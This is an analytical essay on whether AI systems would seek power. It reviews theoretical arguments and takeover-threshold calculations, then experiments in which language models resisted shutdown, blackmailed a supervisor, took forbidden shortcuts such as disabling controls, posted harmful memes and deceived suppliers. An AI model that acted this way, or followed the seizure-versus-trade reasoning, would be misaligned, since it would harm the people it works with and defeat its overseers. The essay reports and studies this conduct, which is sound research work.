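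One critic replied that this success came only after researchers had worked hard on methods that stop networks from merely memorising examples, and that scheming might still appear because nobody yet has equally good methods for preventing it. Another reader agreed that treating all goals as equally likely is a bad idea, and thought that even a looser version of the counting argument was weak evidence. According to Turner, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger accepted that one can't count input-output rules in this way, but said his own arguments had counted something else, such as the possible settings of a network's internal numbers. Turner answered that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them.

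The addition example shows that a simple count can be wrong by an enormous factor, but not that training will produce the goals people want. The CoinRun agent also learned a simple pattern, but it was the wrong one. Belrose and Pope are right that the number of bad goals proves little. To be reassured, we would still need to know which goals training favours.

### Turner's second thoughts

Turner applied this criticism to his own theorems. In an essay prompted by a draft of Belrose and Pope's post, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers making them. He regretted having "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". In October 2024 he wrote that he was still proud of the mathematics but sometimes fantasised about retracting the first paper to stop it from misleading people about what training produces.

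He mainly objects to treating reward as an agent's goal. He argues that in modern training, reward is "a tool used to control the strength of parameter updates". When a network does something that earns reward, the training program adjusts the network to do it more often. The result might be an agent that wants reward, an agent that wants something that usually accompanied reward, or a collection of habits that no single goal describes.

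Turner also gave up defending the study of optimal policies. Years earlier, another researcher had told him that this study was misguided because the best possible policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. Turner had replied that physicists make progress by starting with spherical cows and adding realistic details later. The researcher answered that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon. Turner later wrote that he had been "very wrong to disagree".

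Despite these reservations, Turner still thought that the later theorems, about retargetable procedures, were informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as how many diamonds a plan would produce. If training or instructions produce such an AI, the usefulness claim applies to it regardless of how it got its goal. The theorems can't show how often training will produce such an AI, or what it will care about.

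These objections to the theorems would hold whether or not the theorists had projected the behavior of companies or apes onto AI. Turner himself still worries about "competitive pressure to automate decision-making in the economy", which he treats as a real danger rather than a metaphor.

He does think that a borrowed word, "reward", misled people. He guesses that engineers in the 1950s spoke sensibly of minimising cost, that AI researchers by the 1990s spoke of training agents to maximise reward, and that Bostrom then took this to describe what such agents would want. With a different word, every proof would still hold, but fewer readers might have assumed that they were about the goals of trained machines.

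## When does one agent's power cost another?

An agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. A rover that reaches a ridge gains options without reducing anyone else's. The disempowerment claim requires one agent's gain to leave others worse off. A theorem about a lone agent can't establish that, so the argument needs a premise about other agents.

Turner and colleagues' conjecture that optimal policies gather resources at others' expense covers only discount rates close to 1, and they say they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" seeking POWER tends to disempower others. They point to earlier work on two-player games between a human and an artificial agent, in which an agent built to minimise the human's influence over events became hostile and one built to maximise it became helpful. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) develops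 the helpful version, and cautiously suggests that pursuing a measure of human power might be a safer objective for AI than pursuing utility directly. All these designs make the effect on people part of the agent's goal, which leaves the harder case of an AI whose goal has nothing to do with people's power.

### Crows and larks

A farmer might shoot crows because they eat the grain. The same farmer might plough up a meadow because the land is good for wheat, perhaps without noticing that larks nest there.

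An AI could harm people in the same two ways. Out of rivalry, it might take what others would use against it, such as a power station whose staff could cut off its electricity. Out of indifference, it might use up what others need without regarding them as competitors, for example by seizing the same power station to power more computers.

People lose their electricity in both cases, but for different reasons. If the staff would never interfere, the first AI would have no reason to take the station, while the second would take it anyway. The argument from indifference therefore still works when every rival is removed and the people in the story are only bystanders. But it requires that the AI has a use for the electricity, that it gains more than it loses by taking it, and that its goal gives too little weight to the people who go without.

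### Stripping a region the agent doesn't care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of indifference to support Omohundro's claim that AI systems would gather resources. This is the theorem with resources that Tarsney describes. In it, an agent divides its resources among separate regions and acts in each. Some actions require certain resources, and some produce new resources that the agent can use anywhere. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total.

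The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally. Anything it does there is then only a means to something elsewhere. The proofs use what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a course of action that yields new resources and has no permanent cost. Solar panels are their example, since they take energy to make but later pay it back. They prove three results:

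- If an optimal plan leaves enough resources spare for a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region.
- If those resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes some.
- Every optimal plan still takes some if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

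Suppose the difference between the best and worst states of a forest is worth 3 to the agent. If the timber would let the agent gain 5 elsewhere, every optimal plan cuts some timber, even though it cares a little about the forest. If the gain is only 2, the theorem doesn't apply and the agent may leave the forest alone.

These theorems show that the agent would take something, but not how much. A toy example called the Bit Universe addresses that question. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or vice versa. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

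Suppose people live in a region whose bits are 0110, and the agent cares only about another region, whose bits are 0000. Its best plan is to burn all four of the people's bits, leaving XXXX, and use the energy to turn the other region into 1111. The people didn't compete with the agent for anything, and it would have done the same if nobody had lived there.

People may fare badly even if the agent cares about their region. If it values 1s equally in both regions, it can achieve at most five 1s in total, and every plan that does so burns or flips both 0s in the people's region, so people who liked the pattern 0110 would lose it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent either consumes a region or rearranges it to suit its own values.

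### Where trade enters the model

This model represents people only as part of the state of their region, so trading with them is one more way to get resources out of it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this to answer critics who expect capable AI systems to behave well because cooperation benefits them. In the model, the agent trades for as long as trade brings in more resources than force or other means would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may well be the easiest option for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But a machine with what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" could take resources without trading.

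They give a similar answer to people who hope that AI will leave Earth alone because space has so much more energy. An agent that can collect sunlight in the asteroid belt still has reason to use Earth's resources if it gains more from them than it uses up in getting them. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or nearly three kilowatt-hours.

That reply is right about an agent that always has a use for more energy, but the model makes taking it unrealistically easy. The agent acts in every region at once, so stripping Earth never delays its work in space. It also knows what each action will do, so people can't surprise it by resisting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can include other agents only if the main agent can predict their responses. They hoped later work would cover agents of similar power competing over resources.

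### POWER with more than one player

Stavrianos studied the case of several agents in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, which came from a project that Turner supervised. Each player in these games receives a random goal and chooses an action without seeing what the others choose. A player's POWER is the highest payoff it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if the other players kept their current strategies.

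In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Stavrianos's main result is a proof that the players' POWER adds up to at least this total, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

In a coin game, for example, Anna and Ben each show heads or tails. Anna wins 1 point if the coins match, and Ben wins 1 point if they differ.

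| Strategies | Anna's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Anna always shows heads, Ben chooses at random | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both choose at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first row Anna is already winning, but Ben could win by switching to tails, so each has the power to win, though they can't both win. When Ben chooses at random instead, his own POWER stays the same, but Anna can no longer count on beating him. Good play removes the mistakes that opponents could exploit. Stavrianos suggests more generally that power becomes scarcer as agents become smarter.

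This theorem assumes rivalry, because in a constant-sum game one player's gain is always a loss to the others. One reader called the result "pretty obvious". Turner replied that it had surprised him, because he had expected the sum to be constant however well people played.

AI systems and people would rarely have exactly opposed goals. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, also considers games in which all players receive the same payoff, so the best outcome for one is best for all. For games between these extremes, it proposes comparing the players' highest possible combined payoff with the sum of what each could get by having its own way. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, the combined payoff is at most 4, and the sum is 6. The follow-up leaves open how such a measure relates to the scarcity of power.

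### Two agents in a maze

Edouard Harris used simulations to study agents whose goals are unrelated instead of opposed. A "human" and an "AI" move around a grid of nine cells, and they can share a cell or pass through each other. In each trial, the program gives each agent a random reward for every combination of the two agents' positions. The human learns its best policy while the AI moves at random. The program then freezes the human's policy and calculates the AI's best policy against it. This setup represents an AI that learns much faster than people do. Averaging the results over many trials gives each agent's POWER for each combination of positions.

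Positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, with a correlation of about −0.5, even though the agents' rewards were independent. The human had the most POWER when it was in the centre of the grid and the AI was in a corner. When both agents had identical rewards, the correlation between their POWER was 1, and the human benefited from having the AI in the centre. The agents' POWER stopped being negatively correlated once the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

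Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells and tested what happened if they couldn't share a cell. The correlations between the agents' POWER were:

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could block each other, short-sighted agents became slightly less opposed, while far-sighted agents became more opposed. Short-sighted agents both lost options when they stood side by side, so both did better by keeping apart. The far-sighted AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Evidence of this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above a discount rate of 0.9.

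The goals in these simulations are less unrelated than they sound, because each agent's reward depends on where both agents are. For example, the AI might be rewarded for being in a corner while the human is in the centre. Whenever the AI moves, it changes the reward the human would get in each position. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and the agents could pass through each other, neither could affect the other, and the correlation between their POWER would be exactly zero. Unrelated goals therefore produce conflict only if the agents can also get in each other's way, whether by blocking a corridor, using up a shared resource or changing something the other cares about.

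The simulated human is also unusually helpless. It keeps following a policy it learned before the AI became capable, so it can't adapt, bargain or retaliate. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs rather than a systematic study. The results show that conflict can arise between agents that were not designed as opponents, but they don't establish how common it would be outside such mazes.

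### Forty units for certain

Even if two agents want the same resource, taking it by force may not be the best plan. Suppose there are 100 units of something that both people and an AI can use. By trading, the AI gets 40 units for certain. By seizing, it gets all 100 with probability q and otherwise nothing. What it should do depends on how much it values additional units:

- An AI that values every unit equally expects 100q from seizure, so it seizes if q is above 0.4.
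- An AI whose utility is the square root of the number of units gets √40, or about 6.3, from trade and expects 10q from seizure. It seizes only if q is above about 0.63.
- An AI that needs only 5 units has no reason to seize, whatever q is, because trade already gives it more than it can use.

Resources would be useful to all three agents up to a point. Whether each agent would take them from people depends on the shape of its utility function and its chance of success.

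Carlsmith has since developed a framework for this kind of choice. To seek a takeover rationally, an AI has to be able to make plans, carry them out and include takeover among the plans it considers. It also has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to bring its benefits by then. Its decision then depends on how satisfied it would be without taking over, how much it would value having taken over, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed and how much it would dislike failing.

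We can add these factors to the example. Let T be the value of trade, G the value of a successful seizure, c the cost to the AI, by its own values, of what it has to do to succeed, and L its loss if it fails. As long as the seizure would be worth something to it after these costs, it seizes when

q > (T + L) / (G − c + L).

With T = 40, G = 100 and no other losses, the threshold is 0.4, as before. If the AI objects to lying and violence enough to subtract 30 from the value of success, the threshold rises to 0.57. If it would instead lose 60 by failing, perhaps because people would destroy what it already has, the threshold is about 0.63. If both apply, it is 0.77. Fighting may also destroy some of the units. If it would destroy half, an AI with neither the objection nor the loss from failure would need a q above 0.8.

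### When takeover is easy

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky present it, relies heavily on the assumption that some AI systems will be able to take over the world very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many different routes. If q is 0.99, the first and second AIs both seize the resource, and so does an AI with both of the costs above. Having many routes also matters, because an AI that objected to killing could look for one that didn't require it, which would reduce c. When takeover is this easy, small differences in AI systems' goals hardly affect the result.

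At q = 0.5, the AI that values every unit equally prefers to seize, while the square-root AI and the AI with both costs prefer to trade. Tarsney's results fit this pattern, since they are most predictive for an agent that has near-absolute power within reach.

The ease of takeover matters even more for AI systems with modest goals. Bostrom's AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips would use the world's resources only to check its count. Suppose trade leaves the AI that needs 5 units 99.9% sure of having them, and a successful takeover would make it completely sure. If it would lose the units by failing, it should attempt a takeover only when q is above 0.999. Carlsmith similarly argues that even a 1% chance of losing its paperclip would make a takeover less appealing to an AI that wants just one.

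Carlsmith still thinks the situation would be extremely scary if AI systems became able to take over so easily. But before then, developers may have weaker systems for which the balance is closer, and he thinks those systems could help make the later ones safe.

### Why not simply trade?

Some critics think lawful trade would serve most goals better than violence. People have different goals, yet they mostly get food and housing by paying for them. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its services and buy an enormous number. War is wasteful and risky, and other AI systems would have their own reasons to resist an attacker. These critics add that if different values alone made agents attack, history would contain far more attempts to take over the world.

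This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI with unusual goals would automatically turn to force. It is weaker as a forecast, because people have mostly lived among others of roughly equal ability whose work they needed. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that modern humans also had reasons to trade with Neanderthals instead of fighting them, but the Neanderthals died out, in this reader's view largely because of humans.

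In the example, a more capable AI is likely to have a higher q, and it may also gain less from trade. If it could make most of what it used to buy, trade might bring it only 10 units. The first AI would then seize at any q above 0.1 and the second at any q above about 0.32.

Lawful trade also doesn't guarantee that people stay in control, judging by Kulveit and colleagues' argument. At least one defender of trade accepts that AI systems could lawfully earn most of the world's wealth but thinks this would not be very bad. The disagreement is more about values than about what AI systems would do.

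### Giving AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect human-level AI systems to have goals that people don't share, which would put the two sides in strategic competition. They argue that under present law this competition is probably a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, even though conflict does both of them great harm.

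Suppose peace is worth 50 to each side. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 60 and leaves the opponent with 0, and if both attack, each gets 20. Each side then does better to attack whatever the other does, getting 60 instead of 50 or 20 instead of 0. If trade makes peace worth 70, each side does better to keep the peace as long as the other does. But a side that expects an attack should still attack, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

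*AI Rights for Human Safety* therefore proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms, so that people and AI systems can make small, repeated trades that benefit both. In a commentary for LawAI, Salib and Goldstein note that corporations and nation-states already have such rights. They expect the rights to reduce conflict with AI for the same reason the rights reduce it within economies and between countries.

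Their proposal fits the 100-unit example well. An AI that can't legally own anything may expect to keep none of what it earns by trading, so T could be 0 instead of 40. If it values every unit equally and has nothing to lose, any chance of a successful seizure is worth taking. Secure property rights would raise its threshold to 0.4, but they would do little to restrain an AI with a q close to 1, since it wouldn't need a court to protect what it had.

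A deal can also fail when both sides would prefer it to war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) uses a standard bargaining model of war to argue that two causes of failure are especially likely between AI and people. One is poor information, because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work. If people think an AI has a 30% chance of winning, an offer of 40 units seems generous to them. An AI that values every unit equally and knows its chance is 60% would reject it.

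The other cause is that the two sides may be unable to make credible promises to each other. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of winning a conflict now, but everyone expects it to have a 90% chance in five years. It would accept 40 units today, but people can't rely on it to keep accepting 40 once it could expect 90 by force. That gives them a reason to disable it while they still can, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, even if it would otherwise be content to trade.

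## What AI systems do with and without competition

The agents discussed so far have been hypothetical robots and mathematical abstractions. Since 2025, researchers have also tested language models, the systems behind chatbots, by giving them tools and long tasks and recording what they do when they meet an obstacle.

An experimenter could test whether competition causes power-seeking by giving the same model the same task with and without a rival. Few experiments do this. Most have no rival or have one in every condition, so they can show that a behaviour occurs but not how a rival changes it.

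### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, asked thirteen leading models to solve maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

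The models in this test had no opponent and weren't competing with anyone for the problems or the computer. Like the coffee robot's owner, the person who arranged the shutdown was a rival only in the sense that their plan would interrupt the task.

Thorstad doesn't find the resistance surprising, because the models had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt them. When Palisade added a request to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. Palisade also found that the request's position in the prompt could matter a great deal. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* mentions stricter prompting that raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%.

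In July 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* counts the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem and so let the shutdown happen. Over 1,000 attempts at each version, it complied:

- 7% of the time in the original setup
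- 84% of the time when the prompt warned it that it must allow a shutdown
- 100% of the time when the prompt also made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, and how to comply
- 100% of the time when the prompt added that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped
- 100% of the time when the shutdown came after it had finished the maths.

o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the clarified instructions. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a "survival drive". Gemini also seemed to treat the shutdown notice as a possible trick. In a third of the attempts where it did not comply under the original setup, its written reasoning included a question about whether the notice was part of the real challenge.

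The last result on the list is strong evidence against a survival instinct, because a system that valued staying on for its own sake would have as much reason to resist shutdown after finishing the maths as before. It is much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence. LeCun pointed out in 2019 that the coffee robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and these models behaved the same way once they had finished the maths.

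A reader raised this objection in the comments on the DeepMind post, and one of the researchers replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. A model might resist shutdown because it would prevent the model from completing its current task, or because training had given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. The researcher thought the first kind, together with a habit of following instructions, explained everything they had seen. The reader answered that the theory had never depended on a separate general tendency, because a model that reasons about more tasks will find self-preservation useful for more of them.

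The reader is right about what the theory says, but its stronger claims depend on how strongly this reasoning influences a system. In DeepMind's tests, one clear instruction overrode it every time. The reader expected such instructions to fail eventually because nobody can list every harmful shortcut in a prompt. Mallah had made a similar point about safeguards in the coffee robot's objective.

### Shortcuts at work

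In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) looked for similar behaviour in ordinary office work. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and could cover the gap by taking credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent had to preserve a training run, and could disable the controls that were about to end it. The agent had no competitor in any of the tasks.

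The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or about 5%. The researchers ran every task under eight conditions, with 210 runs in each. Their results for seven of the conditions work out as follows:

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
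| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The models took shortcuts most often when the official procedure couldn't finish the job. When the rules permitted a shortcut, they almost never took it unless it helped. Raising the stakes made no difference. We would expect this pattern if the models took shortcuts partly because shortcuts were useful, and it appeared when the models had no rival.

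Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for two-thirds of the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. In the budget task, where the official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Like the farmer's larks, the team that lost credits was left worse off even though GLM-5.1 wasn't competing with it.

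These results could also come from a habit of finishing tasks by any available means, without much thought about goals. In most cases the researchers could trace, the model tried the official procedure before taking the shortcut. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4, and so did an approved way to report that the official procedure was blocked. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. Their experiment therefore offers some support for the claim that AI systems pursue useful means, but none for the claim that they would disempower anyone.

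According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team also found that the risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost nothing when the prompt didn't stress the importance of the model's goal. The team added that businesses almost never include such emphasis in their prompts.

### Threats without an opponent

In Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, models handled email for fictional companies. In the best-known case, which Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could work out from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

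Anthropic's researchers varied whether the models faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal in their instructions. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict could be enough to produce harmful behaviour, and with neither present, the models didn't blackmail anyone. The comparison shows that something in the situation triggered the blackmail, but it doesn't show that a competitor did, because the models weren't trying to outperform anyone.

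The main alternative explanation is that the models were role-playing. The scenario included an affair, a deadline and an email account, which make blackmail the obvious next step in a story. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe this as a general problem with fictional tests, and used realistic office work partly to avoid it.

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) separated the threat of elimination from other kinds of pressure. In their simulation, a model reads about a news event, chooses an internet meme about it and posts the meme to an online community to earn points called karma. Some memes are harmful, for example because they contain slurs or call for violence. The prompt includes a warning that moderators may remove such posts.

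Ten models first played alone, with ordinary instructions and then with instructions that made their survival in the simulation depend on reaching a karma target. Every model chose harmful memes more often under the second set, and the average rate rose from 43% to 58%. The researchers then tested parts of the second set separately on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B. Telling the models to maximise karma aggressively didn't increase harmful choices, and neither did threatening language or a higher target. A rule that removed any model that missed the target raised harmful choices from about 30% to 39%, even when it was worded calmly. The size of that increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 17 percentage points.

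The threat of elimination that often comes with competition had an effect here without any competitor. The effect also didn't depend on the model's own survival being at stake. When the researchers repeated the test with the model advising a client instead of playing for itself, harmful choices rose by another 9 points on average. If the model had been acting mainly to protect itself, they should have become less common.

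### One debate under two sets of rules

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, come close to a direct comparison of AI systems with and without competition. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discuss the same questions as a group under two sets of rules. One was an ordinary debate. In the other, they told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game with a single winner and that the loser "will be removed from the platform".

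Another AI model scored each contribution for exaggerated claims, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. On persuasive essays, the combined misconduct score rose from 0.27 in the ordinary debate to 1.18 in the contest. On difficult factual questions, it rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. The essays' factuality score fell from 0.50 to 0.26. Adding a judge who gave fair comments on the work reduced the essays' misconduct score to 0.71.

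So the contest made the models' conduct worse, and the effect was large when there was no correct answer to keep the debate focused. But the contest rules introduced rivalry and a threat of removal together, and after the MemeEconomy results we can't assume that the rivalry was responsible. A version with one winner and no removal would help separate the two, as would a version that removed every model whose work fell below a fixed standard.

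Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament in which all ten models played at once and could see one another's karma. The models chose harmful memes 46% of the time on average, compared with 43% alone under ordinary instructions and 58% alone under the threat of elimination. Individual models differed widely. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 39% alone under ordinary instructions to 22% in the tournament, while Gemma3-27B's rose from 72% to 92%. The tournament also penalised models for posting to the same community, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rivals. Still, the results don't suggest that rivals alone have as large an effect as the threat.

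Models that chose harmful memes more often didn't do better in the competition either. The three that chose the fewest took the top three places in the tournament, and the two Gemma models, which chose the most, finished last.

### Training for an audience's approval

The experiments described so far placed finished models in different situations. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained two small models to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. This is closer to Hendrycks's selection argument, in which competitive pressure affects which systems survive. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the message they preferred, and the training program adjusted the model to write more like the winning message.

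El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check new messages for harmful content. These are the rates before and after the more effective of their two training methods, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments:

| Share of messages with | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist campaign language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
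| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 189% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, where the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after the same training. The gains in persuasiveness were also modest, but at least one also appeared in tests with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

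El and Zou blame market competition, but their experiment can't show that it was the cause. They compare the same models before and after training, but have no comparison group trained without a rival. The same model also wrote both of the messages that the audience compared during training, so a company with no competitors could use this training to choose between two drafts of an advertisement. The experiment therefore shows that training for an audience's approval can make messages less honest, but not whether a second seller would make this worse.

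It would help to train two more groups of models, one on feedback from customers deciding whether to buy the only product on offer, and the other on feedback from customers choosing between competing sellers. If both groups became equally dishonest, the cause would be the reward for persuading people. Even then, the result would be more about deception than power, since El and Zou didn't give their models any chance to gain resources or avoid control.

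### Vending machines, alone and against others

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, has a solo and a competitive version of the same simulation. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business by itself for a simulated year and tries to end with as much money as possible. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that, in the Arena, Claude Opus 5 invented competing offers when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other models, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible breach of American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. Over six Arena games, it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. In one game, its reasoning was that ignoring refund requests would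 save money and carried no clear penalty.

A model can break a truce only if there are other agents to make one with, but it can invent offers and leave refunds unpaid without them. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, told a supplier that it had much lower quotes from other distributors, and Andon Labs says the model made those quotes up. The business magazine Inc. describes this separately from the Arena, where Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel with its rivals. The solo game has no competing vending business, but the supplier is still a rival in a limited sense, because it loses every dollar that the model negotiates off the price.

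Models also behave very differently under the same competition. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds over those six games and still won. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and quoted real prices to suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 did neither and earned less. GPT-5.5 did join price cartels, though. If competition forced models to cheat, the honest ones should have done worse.

In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three newer models six times each on their own and then in four Arena games. According to the company's write-up, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, none colluded but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. We would need the rate of false statements per negotiation, with and without rivals, to learn whether rivals made the models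 more dishonest. There are no solo figures to compare with TechRepublic's figures on truces and refunds.

The goals of the two versions differ too. In one, a model has to make as much money as possible, and in the second it has to make more than the other models. Andon Labs also told models to do whatever it takes to make money. A model might read that as permission to lie, so the misconduct may partly result from following instructions.

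### Lies and cartels among agents

Other experiments have rivals in every condition. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a survival game in which agents announce whom they will attack next, or that they will keep the peace. In the version that didn't permit lying, 44% of the announcements were false. Permission to lie raised this to 65%, mostly because more agents announced one target and attacked another. Some of the false announcements may not be lies, because an agent could have changed its mind between turns.

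In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid against one another for work deceived more than 84% of the time, even when nobody had mentioned deception. Explicit permission to deceive led GPT-5 to put more falsehoods in its bids but didn't help it win more often. A lone bidder who wants a contract also has reason to exaggerate, and the experiment had no condition with only one bidder, so it can't show how many of the falsehoods came from competition.

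Collusion needs at least two firms, so experiments on it can't include a comparison with a single firm acting alone. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reviews experiments in which models with competing profit goals learned to restrict output or divide a market between them without an explicit agreement. It also cites evidence that strict enforcement is necessary to curb this. These results are some evidence against the view that the models simply reproduce rivalry, since they increased their profits by competing less.

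### Have the models learned the part?

Chiang and Pinker said that people project their own rivalries onto machines. Language models could also learn patterns of rivalry from people, because they are trained to predict human writing. That writing includes accounts of wars and takeovers, decades of fiction about machines that refuse to be switched off, and papers on instrumental convergence. A model that resists shutdown may be continuing a familiar story rather than reasoning that staying on would serve a goal.

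On this account, people have put the behaviour into the machine by writing about it, so projection is more than an observer's mistake. Removing every rival from a test wouldn't remove this influence, because even a model working alone has learned from writers who lived among rivals. Blackmail would also harm a supervisor just as much if the model were imitating a thriller.

The two explanations do make different predictions, however. If a model is reasoning from its goal, it should seek power when power is useful, however dull the setting. If it is imitating stories, it should seek power when the setting resembles a story, whether or not power would help:

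| | Reasoning from a goal | Imitating stories |
|---|---|---|
| Power is useful, dull setting | Seeks power | Doesn't seek power |
| Power is useless, dramatic setting | Doesn't seek power | Seeks power |

Several of the experiments described here bear on parts of this table, though none was built to fill in all of it. *Instrumental Choices* comes closest. Its office tasks are dull, and the models took permitted shortcuts in about 8% of runs when the shortcuts were useful and 0.5% when they weren't. Adding critical stakes and existential framing, which should make the setting more like a story, changed almost nothing. When Google DeepMind told models that they would be wiped and replaced, perhaps the most familiar scene in fiction about AI, it likewise found no resistance as long as the instructions were clear.

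Other results fit imitation better. In one version of *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic told the models that their replacement would have the same goal, and many still resorted to blackmail. A model has little reason to protect itself for the sake of a goal that its successor will pursue equally well. The blackmail suggests that the models either valued their own survival or followed the story the scenario set up.

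The harmful memes are another example. Sakib and colleagues calculated that the best harmful meme had about half the expected return of the best harmless one, and it was the worse choice in all 98 events they tested. When they raised the stated chance of removal from 30% to 50%, the models under full pressure didn't choose harmful memes any less often. An agent carefully working out how to survive should have responded to both the lower return and the higher risk. When the chance fell to 20%, however, four models under pressure chose harmful memes 8 to 17 points more often.

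Even this behaviour might involve reasoning from a goal. The prompt included a warning about removals but not the karma each meme would earn, and the models may have learned from human writing that offensive posts attract attention. If so, they were pursuing a goal but had a false belief about how to achieve it. The insults in the debate contest might have the same explanation, since a model might expect them to win over an evaluator.

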